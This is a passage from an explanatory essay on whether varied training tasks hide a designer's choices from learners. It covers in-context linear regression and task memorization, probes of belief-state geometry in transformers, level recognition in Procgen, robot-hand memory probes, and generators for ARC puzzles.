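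ŵ = Σ_i c_i **w**_i, where c_i is proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − **w**_i · **x**_j)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance. Tasks that fit the examples well get nearly all the weight. A learner that expects any task from the Gaussian should use ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the inputs seen so far, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary curve fitting that also pulls the coefficients towards zero. It does not use the M training tasks.

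For every finite M, the list formula gives the lowest possible training error, so in theory a perfectly trained network would use it. With up to about 2^6 (64) tasks, the transformer did. It behaved as if no other tasks existed, performing close to optimally on the training tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones.

With more tasks, the network moved towards ridge regression much faster than the list formula, which also approaches ridge regression as the list fills the space of possible tasks. The effect of more training depended on the number of tasks. With fewer than about 2^14 (16,384) tasks, more training brought the network closer to the list formula. From 2^15 (32,768) onwards, it brought the network closer to ridge regression on both new and training tasks. In the standard run of 128 million sequences, a network with 2^15 tasks had trained on each about 3,900 times, and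 its predictions still did not favour them.

Several checks support this reading. Raventós and colleagues tested the transformer on tasks halfway between two training tasks. When trained on 2^5 tasks, it failed there just as the list formula does, but when trained on 2^15, it matched ridge regression. The network also did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the list, in which each task was replaced by a small cloud of optimal width around it, so it had not merely stored the list imprecisely. Lack of room to store the tasks is not an obvious explanation either, since 2^15 tasks amount to about 262,000 numbers and a transformer of this size has roughly 1.6 million weights.

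A smaller transformer reached the turning point at about 2^11.5 tasks, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it further but reduced accuracy somewhat. With 16 and 32 hidden numbers instead of eight, the turning point rose only to about 2^15 and 2^16 tasks, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

### What survives when the list disappears

The generator's settings are still present in ridge regression, which a one-dimensional case makes easy to see. Suppose that a task is a single slope *w*, which the designer drew from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ² = 1. The noise variance is 0.25. The learner sees one example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. Ordinary curve fitting would put the slope at 2, but the ridge estimate is

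ŵ = xy / (x² + σ²/τ²) = 2 / 1.25 = 1.6

An observer who knows the noise variance σ² can recover the variance of the designer's slopes, τ², from the learner's estimate. Rearranging the formula gives σ²/τ² = xy/ŵ − x² = 0.25, and since σ² = 0.25, τ² = 1. If the designer had drawn slopes with variance 4, the estimate would have been 1.88 instead of 1.6. Without the noise variance, the observer learns only the ratio, because doubling both variances leaves the estimate at 1.6. The mean is easier to find because the learner's estimate before it sees any examples is the generator's mean, which here is 0.

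A learner that had memorized two slopes, −1 and 1.5, would answer 1.5 for the same example. If *y* were 4, it would still answer 1.5, while the ridge estimate would rise to 3.2. Because the learner keeps giving memorized slopes as answers, an observer could identify the individual tasks from them.

In this experiment, when the training tasks were more varied, the learner's behaviour no longer reflected individual tasks but still reflected the generator's mean, variance and noise level. It also reflected the shape of the generator's distribution. When Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the transformer learned the formula that is optimal for that distribution instead of ridge regression. This suggests that transformers don't simply default to ridge regression whatever the source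 of their tasks.

The team compared predictions but did not search the activations for the list of training tasks, so the network could still contain some trace of those tasks without using it.

### When the list comes back

Memorizing the list of training tasks would have lowered the network's training error, so its departure from the exact training distribution needs an explanation. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that networks learn the general rule first because it is easier, but findings differ on how long the rule lasts.

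Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed networks throughout training in nearly the same setting. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it towards the list. They attribute this to a trade-off that changes during training, favouring a simple solution early on and a more complicated one that fits better later.

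Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, put the trade-off into a formula. They treat a network as a weighted mixture of a predictor that knows the list and one that knows the rule behind it. After N steps of training, the log odds in favour of the list are

γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − C

ΔL is how much loss the list saves on the training tasks, and C is a penalty for the list's greater complexity, which they estimate from how far the code and data for each predictor can be compressed. The constant α sets how quickly evidence builds up, and γ scales it. A longer list raises C, while the rule stays the same length however many tasks it produces. After fitting three constants in each of three settings (regression, classification and drawing balls from urns), they found that the formula's odds correlated at 0.98 or higher with where the networks measured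 between the two predictors.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. In their urn experiments, networks kept drifting slowly towards the list of training tasks, even when it was very long. The time needed for the list to dominate their predictions grew faster than the number of tasks and could, by their formula, approach infinity. Raventós and colleagues had trained their small networks four times as long and seen no return to the list, but so slow a drift could easily take longer.

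They also object to Raventós and colleagues calling the result "non-Bayesian". Ridge regression is optimal for the Gaussian from which the list was drawn, though not for the list itself, and a reasoner who began with a strong preference for simple rules might well choose it. This dispute is partly about words. Concealment depends on which prior an outsider would find in the network, and both teams give the same answer for long lists and ordinary amounts of training.

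How much training is enough to bring back the list has a clean answer in one simple case. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study documents on D topics, where each topic is a fixed set of probabilities over K words and each document contains T words on one topic. An ideal learner that has to work out the topics from N documents pays an average extra loss per word of about

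D(K − 1) / 2NT

With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, the extra loss after N documents is 62/N, so it takes about 6,200 documents to bring it down to 0.01. Doubling the number of topics doubles the number of documents needed. The general rule, which adds one to each word's count, belongs to a family with only K² adjustable numbers, so the number of topics doesn't affect how soon a learner finds it. As predicted, one-layer transformers learned the general rule first and later switched to the list. When they switched, they became worse on new topics.

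Cagnetta and Christensen argue that, with unlimited data and training time, a sufficiently expressive and well-optimized model must learn the list of training tasks. Other work suggests that real networks may not learn the whole list. In experiments with Markov chains, where each symbol depends on the one before it, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that a network trained on more than about 2^8 chains memorizes only some of them. A straight-line extrapolation suggests that it would memorize none beyond about 5,000. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds separate phases of memorization and generalization. In that model, error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

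A designer who trains on a finite pool therefore can't rely on its size alone to stop the learner from specializing in particular tasks, because how often the learner meets each task also matters. XLand 2.0's pool of 25 billion tasks is so large that a learner will meet most of them rarely or never. The robot-hand simulator draws new values in every episode instead of reusing a fixed list, so its learner can only specialize in the distribution.

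A learner may not fully retain even the distribution its training tasks came from. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies how much of the task space the training tasks cover, rather than how many there are. The tasks are directions on a sphere, and training uses only those within a certain angle of one pole. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, transformers also did well on tasks around the opposite pole, which were absent from training. The threshold was about the same in every dimension tested. An ideal learner with the exact training prior would have ruled those tasks out. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity differently and also finds that networks can generalize to tasks with zero probability in training.

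If a designer had limited the range, these networks' answers would not have shown it. A preference for simplicity that leads a learner to replace a long list with a short rule can also lead it to drop an exception to that rule. This supports the view that variety removes traces of a designer, but only for settings that a simpler rule can omit. The network can't omit the Gaussian's variance in this way, because no value is simpler for it than another and a wrong value reduces accuracy everywhere.

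### Reading a network's beliefs about a process

So far, the evidence for a prior has come mostly from what networks predict. Researchers have also looked for the corresponding probabilities inside the network, using data from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states at random and emits a symbol with each move. The learner sees only the symbols.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the idea with a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Its three hidden states are the three positions in this cycle. An observer who knows the process but joins at an unknown point gives each position a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the random bit comes next with probability 2/3. If the next symbol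 is also a 1, the observer knows that the second 1 was the random bit and that a 0 must follow.

These probabilities over the hidden states are the observer's belief state. If η is the belief state as a row of numbers, a new symbol *x* changes it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The table T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability of each move that emits *x*, and **1** is a column of ones used to make the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. Each process produces its own pattern of reachable points, which Shai and colleagues call its belief-state geometry.

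They trained a transformer on a three-state process called Mess3, for which an ideal observer's belief states form an intricate fractal. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the observer's belief state at each point in the text from the network's 64 internal activations. The fractal appeared in the probe's output. It emerged gradually as the transformer trained, and it remained when they fitted the probe on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the probe had not simply imposed the shape.

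This control matters because predicting the next symbol doesn't always require the full belief state. In the cycle of 0, 1 and random bit, an observer who has just arrived and one who has seen 1 and then 0 both give the next symbol even odds, but they have different expectations about later symbols. Shai and colleagues tested a process with many such ties, in which two random bits precede a third that depends on whether they match. Distances between belief states explained the distances between the network's representations well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while distances between next-symbol predictions did not (R² = 0.31). For this process, the pattern was spread over several layers and was missing from the last one.

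The probe recovers the network's belief about the process's current state. The rules of the process are represented less directly, in how that belief changes with each new symbol. A network that had learned the wrong transition probabilities would produce a different pattern of points, so the correct fractal is good evidence that the network learned the generator's structure by training on its output.

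### Processes with several parts

Generators usually control many things at once. Tracking every combination of five hidden variables with three dimensions each takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each variable separately takes 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built such a process from five independent parts. The transformer saw each combination of the five outputs as one of 432 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the symbols indicated that the process had parts.

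After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations. If the network had tracked the combinations, it would have taken 135. Larger networks, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. The team then made the parts depend on one another in ways that a network can't capture by tracking each part separately. The networks still separated the parts early in training, which reduced their accuracy, and only slowly added dimensions. So a neat division inside a network doesn't prove that its generator is divided the same way, because the network tends to find parts even where the fit is imperfect.

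In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extend the method to parts that influence each other. They connected two simple automata so that each one's output was the other's input, and trained a transformer on the joint record. Linear probes recovered the belief about each automaton almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When the team replaced the network's belief about one automaton with a belief from a different history, its predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those that fit the other history.

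Such replacement did not affect every process they tried. Merging some symbols, which made the record less detailed, could also destroy the separation and force the network to use more dimensions.

Ehrlich and colleagues call the automata agents, but they also prove that *any* joint process of this kind can be described as two agents responding to each other. So the record alone cannot show that two agents produced it. The network's separate representations of the parts show that this description is efficient for the network, but not whether the parts are creatures, pieces of machinery or a convenient way of dividing up one machine.

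### A hidden variable planted in text

All these processes emit bare symbols, but natural text is much messier. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a designed regularity in ordinary-looking prose. A language model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while a program nudged its activations at every word fragment in one of eight unrelated directions. The program usually kept the same direction, but with probability 0.05 it moved to one of that direction's two neighbours on a ring of eight. Nothing in the language model connects these directions in a ring, so their order is a designer fingerprint in the strict sense that it existed only because Jerpelea chose it.

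Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on the documents. A linear probe recovered the ideal belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49 and identified the correct direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full access to the first model. But most of this performance doesn't require knowledge of the ring, since a control network trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents.

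The better evidence for the ring is how the network arranged the eight directions. Jerpelea first found them in a clear circle, in the right order, but this could have been an artefact, because activations just after a change still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the circle no longer appeared in the two main dimensions of variation. A more targeted search found a plane in which the directions still lay roughly on a ring. Of all 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted best, while in both control networks it ranked near the middle. The fingerprint had therefore reached the network, though only faintly, through text that looks normal to a reader, but the result comes from one planted variable.

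Searches for belief states that nobody planted have been less conclusive. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped features of the language model Gemma-2-9B and looked for groups whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Thirteen groups qualified. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups showed this advantage.

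Levinson also pushed the model towards particular corners and checked whether its text changed as expected. In this steering test, the random groups scored about as well as most of the real ones. Only one group both passed the prediction test and beat all the random groups at steering. It seems to track grammatical person, but the evaluators could not reliably recognize one of its three corners. Even if this is a genuine belief state, it concerns the kind of sentence in progress, not the source of the text.

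### Structure without a concept of the source

In most of these experiments, the network was trained on only one generator. The generator's rules never changed, so the network did not have to represent them as one possibility among several. The rules are part of how it updates its beliefs, much as a person can speak a language correctly without knowing that there are others. A probe can detect the current hidden state because that state varies, but it is less clear what a probe for "the generator" would detect when the generator was always the same.

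A learner that has met many processes has to work out which one it is facing. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six openly available language models with only sequences of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, 30 of which were new designs by the team. Predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off, which the team interprets as the model settling on the rules of the process. After that point, linear probes recovered the belief about the hidden state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of language model and process.

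Changing the activations that the probes had identified changed the predictions in the expected way, so the models were using this information. Probes fitted to one version of a process also worked better on similar versions than on dissimilar ones, which suggests that the activations contain something specific to each generator. But the team had selected 40 processes that the models could predict well, so these figures don't measure how often a language model would succeed on an arbitrary one. The smallest model did worse, and on 10 of the 20 processes in two of the four families it predicted no better than a rule that uses only the previous letter.

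A learner can infer the generator of its tasks, much as a robot controller with memory can infer the current friction. A designer could produce this effect in a simulator by changing the range of frictions between long blocks of episodes, provided the learner's memory lasts through each block. The learner would then have reason to work out the current range, and its prior would describe how the designer chooses ranges. But it would still have no reason to represent those choices as anybody's, because the same range would call for the same predictions whether a person or an unattended process picked it.

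## Does more variety make each single world harder to identify?

More variety seems to make a single world harder to identify in Procgen's games but easier in OpenAI's work with a robot hand. Networks trained on a few hundred Procgen levels can recognize many of them individually, and they do worse on new levels until the training set becomes large. In the robot hand work, controllers that trained on wider ranges of physical properties seemed to hold more information about the particular object in the hand.

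### Recognizing levels from a list

A network that recognizes a level can reuse whatever worked there before. In *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) illustrate how this can fail with a small grid world where the player sees only the adjacent squares. One training level contains a shortcut. A new level has the same opening view but no shortcut, so a network that identifies levels by their opening views will head for a shortcut that isn't there.

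The harm appears as a generalization gap, which is the average score on training levels minus the average score on new ones. Garcin and colleagues rely on an upper limit for this gap that other researchers had derived in 2020:

gap ≤ √(2D² · MI / |L|)

|L| is the number of training levels, and D is the width of the range in which expected scores can fall. MI is the mutual information between the network's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the identity of the level, which means how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the policy carries no information about which level it is in, MI is zero and the gap can't be above zero.

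Suppose that scores range from 0 to 10 and that the network always correctly identifies which of 200 equally common levels it is in. MI is then log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, which is 5.3 in the natural logarithms the formula uses, so the gap can be at most 2.3 points. With 10,000 levels, MI under perfect recognition rises to 13.3 bits, but the limit falls to 0.43 points. The limit falls because the information needed to identify a level grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels, while the formula divides by the number itself.

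Training can push a network to recognize individual levels even when this doesn't help it play. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Suppose that two levels look much the same and call for the same first move, but one has 10 points of reward ahead and the other has 4. A critic that can't tell them apart does best by predicting 7, which is wrong by 3 every time. It can eliminate this error only by using some detail, such as the background, that distinguishes the two levels. The actor and critic often share most of their network, so training builds that detail into layers that the actor also uses.

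To measure level recognition, Garcin and colleagues trained networks on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They also trained a linear classifier to identify the current level from the network's activations after a single picture, without letting the classifier's training affect the network. The classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing.

Garcin and colleagues then compared several ways of choosing training levels across all sixteen games. More level information tended to go with a larger gap (Kendall's τ = 0.53, so the two rankings agreed on roughly three-quarters of pairs) and with smaller errors in predicting reward (τ = −0.28), as the argument about the critic implies. These correlations mix differences between training methods with differences between games, so they don't prove that recognition caused the gap. But ranking the methods by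 the classifier's average accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by the gap.

In the Procgen experiments, Cobbe and colleagues built training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and always trained for 200 million time steps, so the average level received 2 million steps in the smallest set and 2,000 in the largest. As the sets grew, the gap between training and test scores closed, and in many games the training scores also began to rise once the set was large enough. They attribute this rise to the mixture of levels acting as an unplanned curriculum. Networks that relied on memory would be unlikely to improve in this way, because 100,000 levels are much harder to memorize than 100. The networks had probably come to depend on skills that carried over from one level to another.

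Together, the studies by Cobbe and colleagues and by Garcin and colleagues support the claim that variety makes recognition less useful. Whether it also makes recognition less accurate remains untested in these games, because Cobbe and colleagues did not test whether their networks could still tell levels apart, and Garcin and colleagues did not vary the number of levels.

### Measuring the cube in the hand

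The robot-hand controller starts each episode with no information about the current cube's size or mass, and it isn't trained to report them. Akkaya and colleagues looked for this information in the controller's memory. They trained a probe, a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units, to classify a property as above or below its average in the simulator, and tested it on newly drawn worlds.

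At the start of an episode, the probe did little better than guessing. As the hand manipulated the Rubik's cube, accuracy for the cube's size rose to over 80 per cent, while accuracy for its mass stayed between 50 and 60 per cent. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that size matters more than mass for turning the cube's faces. Controllers they had trained to reorient a plain block stored more information about mass, perhaps because they tossed the block around, which required the right amount of force.

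Another probe sorted the cube's size into eight equal intervals, each about 2 millimetres wide. Eight equally likely intervals have 3 bits of uncertainty. The probe's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds and eventually settled at about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely intervals. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the controller stores only as much as it needs to act well. The probe might also have missed some of the stored information, since they had trained it only on memories from 4.8 seconds into an episode.

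The evidence about variety comes from four plain-block controllers trained with ADR, each of which reached wider ranges than the last. At 4.8 seconds, the probe's predictions of the block's size were correct 68 per cent of the time for the controller with the narrowest ranges, and 75, 79 and 83 per cent of the time for the others, from narrower to wider.

The results of this test depend a great deal on which blocks the team used. Akkaya and colleagues say they drew the values from a property's randomization range, but not whether each controller had its own range. If it did, the question became easier as the ranges widened, because fewer of the blocks were close to the average. For example, if every controller's estimate of size had the same typical error of 4 millimetres, the estimate would fall on the correct side of the average about 68 per cent of the time for blocks that differ from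 it by up to 4 millimetres, and about 82 per cent of the time for differences of up to 9 millimetres.

The entropies that Akkaya and colleagues report imply that a typical range was about 3.3 times as wide for the last controller as for the first. The easier question could therefore explain the entire rise, even if no controller measured size better than another. If all four faced the same blocks, the rise is real but could still be due to longer training. The controller with the narrowest ranges had trained for less than a day, and the third for nearly two weeks. A wider range cannot explain the increase within an episode, because the range stays the same throughout.

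*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues, 2020), a study of a two-legged robot called Cassie, comes closer to the needed comparison. The researchers trained some networks in a simulator with fixed physics and others in one that varied 61 physical parameters, then trained a decoder to recover the parameters from each network's memory. The decoder's average error for the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass was 1.77 millimetres with the networks trained on varied physics and 2.99 millimetres with the others. The centre of mass must have varied in both tests, or there would have been nothing to recover. If it varied over the same range in both, an easier test can't explain the difference.

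For most of the other parameters, however, randomization gave no advantage. The decoder could estimate them roughly from either kind of network, probably because any memory of recent movements contains some information about the physics. Siekmann and colleagues varied the centre of mass the most, over 31 centimetres, and suggest that no single gait could cope with that range. But one sturdy gait could handle the whole range of joint masses and damping, so the networks did not need to estimate those.

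A controller can gain more from measuring a property when that property varies over a wider range. Suppose a controller has to match its grip to some property, and its penalty is the square of the mismatch. If the property varies uniformly over a range of width *w*, the best fixed grip suits the middle of the range and has an average penalty of *w*²/12. That is 0.08 for a width of 1 and 0.75 for a width of 3. If measuring the property exactly adds a penalty of 0.1 for lost time, measuring is worthwhile in the wide range but not in the narrow one.

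### What happens when the memory is wrong

To test whether the controller uses what it stores about the cube, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand repeatedly turned the whole Rubik's cube over. Without interference, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later flips about 4, and the controller was most likely to fail early in a trial. These times come only from trials that reached 50 flips. Including the other trials would have made the controller seem to improve even if it had learned nothing, because the hardest worlds would have dropped out along the way.

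In one version, the team erased the network's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips but left the cube and the physics unchanged. The next flip took longer, and then the controller sped up again. It rarely failed right after an erasure, probably because the cube was already in a good position. The memory holds estimates of the physics but also other information, such as recent movements, so this test shows that the controller depends on its memory but not which part matters.

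In a second version, they kept the memory and drew new physical parameters. The flips slowed again and failures became more common, as one would expect if the controller was acting on estimates that were suddenly wrong. It recovered as it handled the cube under the new conditions.

Akkaya and colleagues also tried disabling a random joint of the hand partway through a trial. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the controller never did as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. They suggest that some of what the controller's memory held before the break may have become fixed, or that the controller may have had less time to adjust to the damage.

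Together with the probes, these tests are good evidence that the controller identifies its current world and acts on what it finds. They don't show how this ability changes with the width of the ranges, because the team ran them on a single controller.

### Robots trained to identify their worlds

In more recent projects, engineers often train a network to hold this information instead of waiting to see whether it appears. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) describes a robot hand that handles objects without seeing them. In the simulator, a teacher network receives each object's mass, friction and other properties, while a student network receives only the recent history of the hand's joints. The engineers randomized the objects partly "to give the student a nontrivial inference target", so that it would have to identify its world.

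*Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026) describes legged robots that learn to predict the properties of their own bodies and to move in ways that reveal those properties. Across four types of robot, they predicted many of the properties accurately.

*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an estimate forms in a simulated humanoid climbing stairs that it cannot see. An additional training objective made the network's memory hold enough information to reconstruct the nearby ground, but the controller never received the reconstruction as an input. When the robot's foot first hit a step, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. The estimate rose above 0.5 after more contacts, then moved back towards the true value about a second after the first collision, once the robot had a foot on the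 first step.

Pan and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the last layer before the network's output. The probes recovered the true slope with an R² of 0.66 and the network's reconstruction of the slope with an R² of 0.93. That layer therefore reflects the network's estimate, including its errors, more closely than it reflects the true slope.

These three projects can't show whether variety alone would have produced the information, because their training explicitly required it. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) also questions how deep such knowledge goes, arguing that networks of this kind pick up correlations between recent movements and physical properties without learning to predict how the system behaves. In a severe disturbance, the networks have difficulty identifying what has changed, and the robot reacts to problems instead of anticipating them.

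### Why both findings can be true

The Procgen classifier and the robot probes test for different kinds of information. The classifier identifies one of 200 levels, which helps a network only if it encounters that level again. An estimate of a cube's size is useful even for a cube the controller has never handled. Adding levels makes remembering them less useful, since each comes up less often and there are more to learn. When physical properties vary more widely, a fixed response suits fewer worlds, so measuring those properties becomes more useful.

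The limit on the generalization gap is consistent with both effects. The robot simulator's training worlds almost never repeat, so their number, |L|, is enormous. With a million equally common worlds, a controller that identified each one perfectly would have 20 bits of information about its world. If scores range from 0 to 10, the gap would still be at most about 0.05 points.

Training on varied worlds does not encourage an agent to measure each one if nothing useful is hidden. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, gave a network with memory several attempts in a row at the same level of CoinRun, so it could use what it had learned in earlier attempts. Even after training on 10,000 levels, the network did not improve over repeated attempts at 20 new ones. CoinRun's physics never changes and the screen shows most of what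 the player needs, so training may have done little to reward the use of memory.

Mandi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the failure of another method on a set of robot-arm tasks. The tasks look so different that the network can identify each one at a glance, so it never has to learn to infer the task from experience. This might not be the whole explanation in CoinRun, where remembering a layout should have helped somewhat.

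### Can training remove the information?

Garcin and colleagues tried to prevent the network from recognizing levels by changing how often it trained on each one. One method stopped sampling all 200 levels equally and favoured those where the critic's predictions were poor, because good predictions can be a sign that the network has begun to recognize a level. The classifier's accuracy fell from 49 to 34 per cent, the gap narrowed, and scores on the training levels improved slightly.

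Another method chose levels to keep the mutual information low. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 23 per cent and narrowed the gap the most, but it damaged performance on the training levels so much that the smaller gap did not make up for it. Garcin and colleagues point out that destroying all the information in the training data would eliminate the gap, but the network would then play equally badly everywhere.

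The results also varied greatly between games. In Bigfish, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 80 per cent to under 20 per cent, and performance on new levels improved. In Maze, accuracy stayed above 80 per cent with every method, and the gap hardly changed. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the games look like. Some Bigfish levels have a distinctive background, which the network can ignore without playing any worse. A maze's layout also identifies the level, but the network needs it to find the way to the cheese.

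In the four-square maze, identifying which of the three equally common layouts is present takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. A network that goes right whenever it can needs only the 0.92 bits that specify whether the right-hand square is open. Training could remove the remaining 0.67 bits, which specify whether the lower square is open as well, and the network would still reach the exit every time. If training removed all 1.58 bits, the network would have to make the same first move in every layout, and it would walk into a wall in one maze out of three.

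Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. If observations reveal something about the level, and some internal state occurs more often in one level than it does overall, the network's internal states must carry some information about the level. Their example is an assembly-line inspector who accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The most compact network for this job has two internal states, "accept" and "reject". Suppose a tenth of the parts are defective in one level and half in another, and the levels are equally common. Knowing the network's state at a random moment then provides 0.15 bits of information about the level, although the network stores only its decision.

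They also split what a network knows about any quantity into a part that depends on recognizing the level and a part that doesn't. If Z is the network's internal state, Y the quantity, L the level and I mutual information, then

I(Z;Y) = I(Z;Y|L) + [I(Z;L) − I(Z;L|Y)]

The first term on the right is the information the internal state carries about Y within a given level, and the bracket is the level-specific part. In the earlier example, where the coming reward is 10 or 4 points, a critic that identifies the level has one bit of information about that reward, all of it in the bracket.

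This suggests that giving the actor and the critic separate networks is a less damaging way to suppress recognition. The critic can then learn to recognize levels without building that information into the actor, and engineers can discard the critic after training. When Garcin, McInroe and colleagues did this on Procgen with a standard algorithm, information about the level fell by 20 per cent in the actor and rose by 35 per cent in the critic. Performance did not suffer, and the separate networks did better than a shared network with four times as many parameters.

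The actor still had most of its information about the level, and reducing it further does not always help. Some algorithms feed what the critic has learned back into the actor. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues found that this increased the actor's information about the level, but also improved performance when the algorithm used large and varied batches of experience. They think the improvement came from information about rewards that holds in every level. Randomly altering the images during training also raised scores, with little effect on level information.

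All these methods are limited as ways to hide a designer because they only reduce information that distinguishes one level from another. A feature that is identical in every level contains no such information. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right, and a network can learn to always head right. That habit carries no information about which level the network is in, so even training that removed all such information would leave the habit unchanged.

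## Can the generating program be worked out from its output?

The features that all levels share come from the program that makes the levels, so a learner that worked out the program would know all of those features. That possibility shaped the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of machine intelligence that François Chollet presented in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to draw a green border around each pink rectangle and fill its holes with yellow.

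Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made most of the thousand puzzles by hand. An earlier test, the C-Test, had generated its puzzles with a program, which he considered a weakness. A test's developer has to write the program, so it is presumably simple, and a solver that reverse-engineered it could solve every puzzle without any general intelligence. Chollet also argued that a fixed "master" program limits how varied and complex its puzzles can be. Handmade puzzles would be more varied and less likely to share an unforeseen shortcut.

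If Chollet is right, designers can't expect a generator to hide them. But his argument depends on the assumptions that generators are simple, that knowing one is enough to solve its tasks, and that handmade tasks contain nothing equivalent for a solver to find.

### Knowing the program and solving the task

Generators are usually short compared with their output. XLand's 10^37 games, for instance, come from a handful of small numbers. But a short program can still be hard to find. The length also depends on what counts as part of the program, since a generator that takes its scenes from a library of photographs is short only if the library doesn't count. Chollet suggested that future tests draw on an outside source of this kind, because nobody could compress it into a few rules.

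It is less safe to assume that knowing the generator is enough to solve its tasks. A generator often starts from the answer, while the solver has to work back to it. Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, wrote generators for ARC puzzles and usually found them much easier to write than solutions, because the generator has the finished output grid and can hide parts of it to make the input. For example, a program might draw a symmetrical pattern, save it as the output and blank out a patch to make the input. Someone who knows this still has to find the axis of symmetry in each new grid.

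In extreme cases, knowing the generating program is almost useless for solving its tasks. A program of a few lines could choose two 300-digit primes and output their product as a number to be factored. A solver who had read the whole program would still have no practical way to find the factors.

But knowing the generator usually makes the search easier. An XLand 2.0 player who knew that every solution takes at most four transformations would have far fewer sequences to try. If a generator can produce only a few million puzzles, a solver can run it on every seed until the output matches the given puzzle, then read off the answer. Chollet's argument therefore works well against generators that have few seeds or are easy to run backwards, and less well against others.

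### Generators for handmade puzzles

Programmers have since written generators for the handmade puzzles. ARC-GEN has 400, one for each puzzle in ARC's training set. Each takes parameters such as the positions and sizes of rectangles, and the right values reproduce every original example exactly. If the user leaves the parameters blank, the program picks them at random. For the puzzle with the pink rectangles, it draws three boxes on a 15-by-15 grid, each two to seven squares along a side, and tries again if they overlap. Moffitt had to infer these settings from three original examples.

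The same examples can fit more than one generator. In one puzzle, every row of a three-by-three grid has one grey square, and its position determines the colour of the whole row. ARC-GEN always makes three-by-three grids. RE-ARC, an older collection of generators, also makes wider ones. It divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd square. Both generators are consistent with all the examples in the original puzzle.

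Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five language models to write each puzzle's rule as a program from the original examples. When they tested these programs on RE-ARC's broader range of grids, accuracy fell to about 3 per cent. They do not blame the models, because the examples gave little reason to expect the broader rule. A few outputs can be enough to work out what a generator does in similar cases, but not what it would do in others.

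ARC-GEN is a collection of 400 programs, not the master program that worried Chollet, and someone who knew them all still couldn't predict the next puzzle. To do that, a solver would need a description of how the author invents puzzles. Chollet had partly supplied one by listing the knowledge the puzzles assume: objects hold together and influence each other by contact, some processes are directed at a goal, quantities go up to about ten, and shapes can be symmetrical or sit inside one another. He also conceded that many puzzles might overlap in concept.

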